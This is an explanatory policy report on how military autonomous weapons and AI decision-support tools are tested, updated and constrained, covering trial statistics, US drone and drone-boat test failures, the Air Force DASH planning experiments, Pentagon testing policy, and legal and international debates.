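To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 5 per cent, testers need 59 trials without a failure. Fifty-eight are just too few, because a system with a 5 per cent failure rate would have a 5.1 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁸) of passing them all. A claim of less than 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, and a claim of less than 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so 100 trials without a failure support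 a claim of less than roughly 3 per cent.

Smaller trials prove little. The Ukrainian defence ministry gave each drone maker at most three attempts in its September test. Even three hits out of three would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below 63 per cent.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it will reject many good systems. The third column of this table shows how often a system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass a test meant to show that the rate is below 5 per cent.

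| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% passes | Trials to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

A buyer who runs 124 trials is therefore much less likely to reject a good system than one who runs 59. Both have to set the number of trials and the allowed failures in advance, because otherwise a maker could keep testing until it got 59 successes in a row by luck. If developers change the software after trial 40, the first 40 trials tested only the old version, and the count should start again.

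### Why an enemy can make a good result worthless

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet. Fifty-nine runs without a failure over the same field on a sunny afternoon are evidence of how reliable the system is over that field in sunshine. More runs there would not show how reliable it is over a forest in fog.

Suppose a drone fails in 1 per cent of attacks in clear air and 40 per cent of attacks through smoke. If testers fly it only in clear air, they will measure a 1 per cent failure rate however many trials they run. In a war where defenders use smoke against a fifth of attacks, the drone would fail 8.8 per cent of the time. If the defenders notice that smoke works and use it against four-fifths of attacks, the failure rate would rise to 32.2 per cent with no change to the software.

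Unlike bad weather, a competent enemy looks for the conditions in which a drone fails and creates more of them. The failure rate under the worst condition the testers found is therefore often a better guide to combat performance than the average rate. Even the worst-case rate doesn't account for countermeasures the enemy invents later.

### What failed in US trials

Most reported failures of US autonomous systems happened before anyone tested them against a clever enemy. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Soon afterwards, a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test, according to an Air Force summary cited in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In January 2025, a Ghost X, the updated version of the Anduril drone that had struggled in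 Ukraine, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle during a Navy exercise because they hadn't followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Four sailors wrote in the follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage from the Journal in which the sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

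Drone boats from two other makers, BlackSea Technologies and its rival Saronic, collided during a Navy test off California in July 2025. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, the other hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A person with direct knowledge of both incidents told Reuters that they were caused by a mixture of human error and software failures, including broken communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

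The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause.

These accounts describe problems with launches, rotors and software from different companies that didn't work together. None attributes a failure to jamming, decoys or an overload of targets, so they are weak evidence about robustness. They do show why a buyer should test the assembled system, because parts of a boat that work on their own can fail when connected.

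Anduril responded to reports of failed tests in a blog post, admitting that "we do fail … a lot". It said the incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests that more than 200 engineers carry out each year at six sites, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. To show that testing works, the company described how routine checks had found a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. A Semafor columnist wrote that if failures in testing were the biggest criticism of Anduril, the company was doing very well.

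Two crashes are too few to give a failure rate, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. But a crash matters more in a product that soldiers carry than in a prototype, and Anduril had already described the Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine. On the day of the failed Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million. The company's defence also doesn't address the four sailors' complaints about danger to people and bad guidance from the contractor.

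The Air Force made the same case for testing after a General Atomics YFQ-42A, a semi-autonomous combat drone, crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026. "This is exactly why we test," Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in a statement carried by Breaking Defense. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an AI-generated summary, treats the crash as an AI malfunction, which was a guess because the investigation had only just begun.

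### Error rates in AI-assisted planning

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI tools and human staff worked on the same kinds of planning problem. In the second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the general who presented the results admitted that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

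An account from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, is more favourable and puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both descriptions can be true, since human staff also write plans that don't work. The same account reports that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid and claims that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

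Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and a person would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each. If 90 per cent were valid, 600 would still be wrong, and checking would take just as long.

In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of people's plans, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took fuel, risk and timing into account and produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

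In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. The problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training, and participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents and work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company that made the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance for its software. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that writing these plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could execute.

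The 97 per cent figure is for the best of six tools after careful preparation by its maker, while the 48 per cent figure is for people on unfamiliar ground. The comparison is still useful because people also face unfamiliar ground in war, and Ohlund's team deliberately put its participants under time pressure. A better test would have the force's own staff prepare the data at short notice and let an opposing team add false entries. The published accounts don't mention such tampering.

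### How US testing policy has changed

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress established in 1983, independently judges whether weapons work in combat conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have passed tests in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This evaluation covers most of the test described above.

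In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He said this would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight notes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that his memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth in a letter published by her office (2025) that the decision would "cost service members' lives". Former officials who spoke to Defense One for *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that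 safety might not suffer, because the individual services would still do the testing.

The best evidence on the effect comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its review *Weapon Systems Testing*, sent to Congress on 30 June 2026, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO did not measure the quality of the weapons, and there appears to be no public case of a system failing in combat because of the cuts.

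In January 2026 Hegseth issued a department-wide AI strategy. He ordered the department to become able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and data sharing. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't cancel DOT&E's legal duty to oversee operational tests of major programmes, but it can waive the department's own rules, which probably matter more for software below the cost threshold for a major programme.

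The strategy from the Department of War (2026) includes some testing. One project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve simulation, and another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Either project could provide an adaptive opponent for tests. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

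President Trump signed a broader memorandum on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would be a demanding standard if enforced. Trump gave the department 90 days to update directive 3000.09 and 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. He also told officials to plan an AI test range, subject to funding. The department does not have to publish the test methods, so outsiders may never learn how strict they are.

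### Fielding fast or testing first

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which slow adoption is itself dangerous. He wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department should learn by giving software to operators, collecting their reactions within days and updating it faster than the enemy can adapt. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he called barriers to testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Stanley told Congress in May that the Iran campaign had settled whether AI-enabled warfare works, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

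The evidence from Ukraine supports this position better than the evidence from Iran. If a drone for Ukraine takes two years to test, the enemy will no longer be using the jammers it was tested against by the time it is certified. US forces showed in Iran that they could use the software at great speed, but nobody has published its failure rate there, and the targets processed with it included the school at Minab.

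Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed and call the removal of old barriers long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built anything to replace them. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced AI models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluating the models. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and work around it. Browne and Bailey concede that testing AI may take thousands of simulated runs, which cost money and delay deployment, but they think the consequences of failure in combat justify the expense and delay.

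The deadline to deploy new models within a month comes from the January strategy, though Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to the June memorandum. They are right that the memorandum names no single office responsible for making sure AI systems are reliable, but it does make particular officials responsible for the standard test methods.

Some of the conflict disappears when automated tests are considered separately from trials with real crews. A computer can put 299 prepared questions to a language model in an afternoon, well within a 30-day deadline. With a real crew running four realistic sessions a day, the 59 sessions needed to claim a failure rate below 5 per cent take 15 days, and the 299 needed to claim one below 1 per cent take 75. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time to support only the 5 per cent claim, which may be good enough for a tool that drafts summaries but far too weak for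 one that ranks targets. Even the 15-day test needs people to run it, which is hard to reconcile with halving the office that checks such tests, whatever one's view on speed.

### A German proposal

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the Munich research institute fortiss, proposes a slower sequence. Armed forces buy hardware over decades, while AI models may need updates within hours. To address this mismatch, the paper would adapt testing methods that already work in industries such as car-making and find out which of them still work against an enemy.

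The plan would begin in 2026 and 2027 with tests against hostile interference and trials of jam-resistant radio links. From 2027 to 2029, developers would build an open benchmark for robustness and demonstrate incremental certification, which should spare them from recertifying a whole system after every change. Validation under real operating conditions, with people and machines working together, would follow in 2029 and 2030.

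This isn't German government policy, and fortiss offers itself as a technical partner for the work. European governments also feel pressure to move quickly. Sofia and colleagues describe a €115 million EU fund that aims to award grants within four months and get technology to armed forces within one to three years.

The proposal puts more emphasis on enemy interference at the start than the Pentagon's strategy does, but it brings in real operators only at the end. By 2029 soldiers will have used several generations of these models in war. Ordinary crews could join the first trials, as Air Force staff did in the DASH experiments. Developers in those experiments had only two weeks to build the software for the second round.

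## Keeping a fielded system reliable and limiting its use

A test result reflects the software and the enemy as they were on the day of the test, and both change once the system is in use. A force therefore has to keep updating the system. Some updates will come too late or make things worse, so the force also has to limit the damage the system can do when it is wrong.

### The update cycle

The cycle starts when somebody notices that performance has dropped. Suppose a guided drone normally hits its target in 70 per cent of attacks, and new camouflage lowers that to 40 per cent. After five attacks, a crew will typically have two hits, but even without the camouflage it would have two or fewer about 16 per cent of the time. After 20 attacks, the crew will have about eight hits, and without the camouflage it would have eight or fewer only about once in 200 times. A crew that makes one attack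 a day needs nearly three weeks to collect this much evidence, but 20 such crews can collect it in one day if they pool their records.

Engineers then have to find the cause of the misses, which may be jamming, fog, a faulty batch of cameras or new paint on the enemy's trucks. Retraining the recognition model helps mainly with the paint. To tell these causes apart, engineers need the video, place, time and software version for each miss. If the only recording was on a drone that crashed behind enemy lines, they have very little evidence.

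If the model is at fault, the developers collect and label images of the new paint and retrain the model on them. They have to mix in older images, because a network trained only on the new ones can get worse at recognising ordinary trucks. They then retest the model on both sets of images, send it to the units and tell the crews what has changed. Installing the software takes only hours, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that training people takes weeks.

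The same RAND study compares this cycle with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when both sides kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. Each side needed to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. Withdrawal is easy to neglect, but a crew that keeps trusting a defeated system may be worse off than one that never had it. Defeat is harder to notice with AI, because a deceived recognition model can produce a result that looks normal, whereas a jammed radar often shows its operator obvious noise.

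### Why a slow cycle leaves a force behind

In this hypothetical timeline, an enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 30 days. One force needs 10 days to fix each problem and the other needs 45, and both start work as soon as a countermeasure appears.

| Day | Enemy | Force with a 10-day cycle | Force with a 45-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduces A | Performance drops | Performance drops |
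| 10 | Still uses A | Fix for A arrives | Still waiting |
| 30 | Replaces A with B | Performance drops again | Still waiting for the fix for A |
| 40 | Still uses B | Fix for B arrives | Still waiting |
| 45 | Still uses B | Works normally | Fix for A arrives, 15 days after the enemy stopped using it |
| 60 | Replaces B with C | Performance drops again | Still waiting for the fix for B |
| 75 | Still uses C | Works normally (since day 70) | Fix for B arrives, also 15 days late |

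The share of time for which the system works normally is:

1 − (update time ÷ time between enemy changes)

If the enemy changes again before the update is ready, the share is zero. With the hit rates above, the force that updates faster averages 60 per cent and the slower one 40 per cent, although both have the same drone and equally good engineers.

The force that is slower to adapt is usually behind, but not always. Its old fixes become useful again if the enemy reuses a countermeasure, and the enemy also needs time to deploy new ones, since it can't repaint thousands of trucks in a day. A broader improvement, such as adding an infrared camera, may also work against several countermeasures in a row.

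Hardware can become outdated almost as quickly as software. IEEE Spectrum describes an Estonian device that was obsolete within three months. A buyer who took two months to approve such a device would get at most one month of use from it.

Radio links have changed quickly too. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, reports that FPV drones in Ukraine mainly used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023. By 2025 they had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front couldn't cover the whole range. Changes like this can require new circuit boards and antennas, which a force can't send over a network.

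### How Ukraine, Russia, China and the United States adapt

| Country | How it organises updates | Published timescale | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Developers work close to combat units | Weeks | Interviews with soldiers and makers |
| Russia | Operators report directly to manufacturers | Weeks for changes to the Lancet drone; 6–18 months for adversaries in general | One analyst's reading of open sources |
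| China | The state directs commercial AI work towards military use | None | Inference from doctrine and exercises |
| United States | Formal programmes, with faster routes alongside them | 5–10 years for a new programme; 18–24 months for a fast one | Programme timelines and targets |

Most of these figures come from *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article in a US Army War College journal. Ruzic argues that Western procurement rewards accuracy and complete paperwork rather than the low cost and fast changes that bring success in war.

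Ukraine is the best-documented case of rapid adaptation. Its developers send out software updates while the units they support are fighting, and the Brave1 programme can move civilian technology into combat within weeks. Molloy's 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians also support a pace of weeks, though they don't provide an average. A drawback of the system is that a fix for one drone design may not work on another, and more than 500 companies were making FPV drones by 2025. Ukrainian industry has begun to standardise partly for this reason. Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy the whole system, because it depends on public donations and a tolerance for risk that come from fighting for survival.

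The Lancet's Russian manufacturer responds to operators' complaints within weeks, according to Ruzic, and observers have seen better antennas, warheads and video links on newer versions. Ruzic also gives a longer figure of 6 to 18 months, which may describe whole systems instead of single modifications, but he doesn't explain the difference. Sanctions interrupt the supply of Western components and force Russian engineers to use worse substitutes.

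Ruzic acknowledges that he deduced his account of China from outside signs, such as state control of technical standards and a March 2026 exercise with autonomous boats. An exercise can show that boats coordinate well, but not how soon developers would repair them after an enemy found a way to jam them. China has not fought a recent war that would provide that evidence.

The gap between 5–10 years in the West and weeks in Russia exists partly because the first figure covers a new weapon from concept to fielding, while the second covers a change to an existing one. Western firms can also update existing products quickly. German contractors send software to Ukraine in response to combat feedback, and Palantir added its checks on old intelligence to Maven within about seven months of the Minab strike. A fair comparison would measure the time from the first report of a problem to a working fix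 in soldiers' hands, but no country appears to publish that.

"The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September as he announced the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command will supply drones and robotic systems to all the services. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office preparing for the command will also test a purchasing method that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. The command is due by October 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

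Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the barriers to faster adoption, but warns that by then it might be too late to redesign training and logistics. He recommends modernising tests and oversight instead of eliminating them, partly because soldiers won't use AI they don't trust.

### When a quick update brings in a new fault

Every update can break something that worked. If each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, a force that updates weekly has a 65 per cent chance of at least one in a year. A monthly update contains about four times as many changes, and if it also carries four times the risk, the yearly figure is 63 per cent. The figure would fall to 22 per cent if each monthly update carried the same risk as a weekly one. Frequent updates are therefore not much more dangerous unless developers shorten the tests to keep to the schedule.

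MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September, the Pentagon has required developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models and important datasets they used, which would help them trace a fault later.

By contrast, a September memo on counter-drone weapons forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, and allows ten days for legal reviews (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). This reduces duplication, but a small change to the way software ranks radar tracks can alter which aircraft it fires at, so the rule's safety depends on correctly judging which changes are material. The memo also allows conditional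 or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, so crews can use a system under restrictions while testing continues.

A force can also release an update in stages. If it sends new guidance software to 50 of its 1,000 drones first, a fault in the update affects only those 50. The other 950 keep flying with the old version, so for a few more days they still perform poorly against whatever the update was meant to counter. Crews also need a way to go back to the previous version without waiting for an engineer.

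The White House's June memorandum says that no company or enemy may be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects crews from unexpected shutdowns and changes, but it also means suppliers need approval for every significant fix.

### Limits on area, time and target

A weapon that may attack only inside a marked area for a fixed time can't make mistakes anywhere else. If a drone may search a box two kilometres wide for ten minutes, planners need to check only that box for civilians and friendly troops, and their check has less time to go out of date. These limits also let some targets escape. A tank in the middle of the box could drive out of it in two minutes at 30 km/h.

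The geographic limit also depends on the accuracy of the drone's position estimate. If spoofing shifts that estimate by five kilometres, the drone will enforce the limit in the wrong place. The drone therefore needs a second position check, such as terrain matching, and should stop its attack if the two positions disagree.

Restricting target types works best when the permitted targets look unlike anything civilian. An active air-defence radar or a warship on open water is much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than a military truck in a town. A force that excludes trucks gives up many legitimate targets, and the enemy may respond by moving more of its supplies in civilian-looking vehicles. The restriction also fails whenever the software misidentifies an object, so it needs to be combined with a limit on where the system can attack.

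A high confidence threshold reduces false detections but causes the system to miss more targets. It gives little protection in unfamiliar conditions, where software can be confident and wrong. A separate check should compare the input with the training data and stop the system from acting if they differ too much. This check would sometimes stop the system just when an enemy has changed its appearance, which is when crews most want it to work.

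### A cap on approvals

For decision-support systems, a commander can cap the number of targets that staff may approve in an hour. The cap should be based on how long a proper check takes. Twenty reviewers who need at least 15 minutes for each target can approve at most 80 an hour. If the software proposes 120 in an hour, the other 40 wait, and some mobile targets will escape.

The cap also limits the harm from a bad update. If staff discover after three hours that a new model has been mislabelling buildings, they have at most 240 approvals to recheck. Commanders could let staff move an enemy launcher that is about to fire to the front of the queue, but they should count and review these exceptions, or staff will soon label every target urgent.

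### What a system should do when it loses a link or sensor

A drone that loses its link can return, crash in an empty area, wait for the link to come back or continue alone. Returning is usually safest for people on the ground, but it lets the enemy stop an attack just by jamming the link. Suppose a drone hits 70 per cent of its targets when it can finish its attack, and jamming cuts the link in 30 per cent of sorties. If every jammed drone turns back, the overall hit rate falls to 49 per cent.

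A reasonable compromise is to let a drone that loses its link continue only if the operator had already confirmed the target. This saves attacks that lose the link after lock-on, when terminal guidance is most useful, and prevents the drone from choosing a target nobody has seen. If the camera loses the target, the drone should abort instead of attacking the nearest similar object. Some drones will then miss targets that they would have hit under a less restrictive setting.

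Defensive systems are harder because switching them off isn't safe. If a ship's IFF fails, automatic fire endangers friendly aircraft, and ceasing fire endangers the ship. The crew need a slower backup method they have practised, such as getting identifications from another ship by voice. They also need the display to show clearly that IFF has failed, which would have helped the watch on Gettysburg.

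### The Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza lost its sensors in an attack and had too little to back them up. Israel had completed a major upgrade of the barrier in 2021, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and machine guns that soldiers fired remotely from control rooms. On 7 October 2023, Hamas launched thousands of rockets and used small drones to drop explosives on towers and remote guns. Its fighters then broke through the fence in many places, while soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see much of the border.

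In early 2025, the Israeli military published the main findings of its inquiries, putting much of the blame on assumptions made long before the attack. Commanders believed that Hamas didn't want a large war and that they would have warning from intelligence if that changed, so few troops were near the fence that morning. Planners had expected a ground attack at no more than eight points, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes, so the attack saturated the defence as well as blinding it. A force sized for eight breaches would have left more than 50 routes open even if every camera had kept working.

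AI played very little part in this. Software helped to flag movement in the sensor data, but soldiers watched the screens and fired the guns, and the published findings don't appear to trace the failure to a machine-learning error. The case is good evidence about relying on sensors and remote control, but weak evidence about AI. More accurate recognition software would not have helped once its cameras were lost.

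An adequate fallback would have included troops close enough to reach several breaches, communications that didn't depend on the towers, and an order to treat a sudden loss of cameras as an attack. This is expensive because it means keeping soldiers on guard for years against an attack that may never happen, and one of the main reasons to build a barrier full of sensors is to need fewer soldiers.

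### What the law of armed conflict requires

*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties already apply to autonomous weapons, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for a weapon or its software.

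How much reliability these legal duties require depends on the setting. A recognition model that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one might be acceptable in an empty desert, but in a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles it would produce about ten false targets. A commander who knows this and has time for a second check, but skips it, would find it hard to argue that they took feasible precautions. The area limits and fallbacks described above can therefore help a force meet its legal duties.

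### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or stop or request instructions. If jamming cuts its link to the operators, it can't get instructions, so under this rule it has to stop if it can't stay within those limits.

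The directive contains no numerical standard either. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. After fielding, programmes must monitor the weapon and retest changes to confirm that critical safety features still work.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures have changed too much for the old approval to cover it. In a war like Ukraine's, countermeasures could change that much within months. Officials would then have to review quickly, interpret the rule loosely or use the waiver for urgent military need.

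Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against saturation attacks don't need the senior review if they fire only at equipment, such as missiles and drones. This exemption probably covers an automatic mode like Patriot's, but exempt systems still need tests and a legal review. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which seem to include decision-support software such as Maven. Its rules on stopping an attack therefore don't help when such software gives a person a wrong target.

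The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But as of February, the office that promotes such practices had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, so project staff had few people to ask.

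The policy may soon change. Trump's deadline for updating the directive passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. His June memorandum also requires a review every year. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions because officials and companies still disagree on what an autonomous weapon is.

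The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. A version approved in April, which Bloomberg reviewed, envisions systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). It says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about future war.

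### Where states disagree

States mostly accept that existing law covers these weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. They debated the question in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, although Ukraine depends heavily on AI-guided drones.

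The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

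A ban on unpredictable weapons would make reliability under countermeasures a separate legal test. States would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, and whether one that passed still qualifies after its software changes. Because the convention works by consensus, any party can block a decision on either question.
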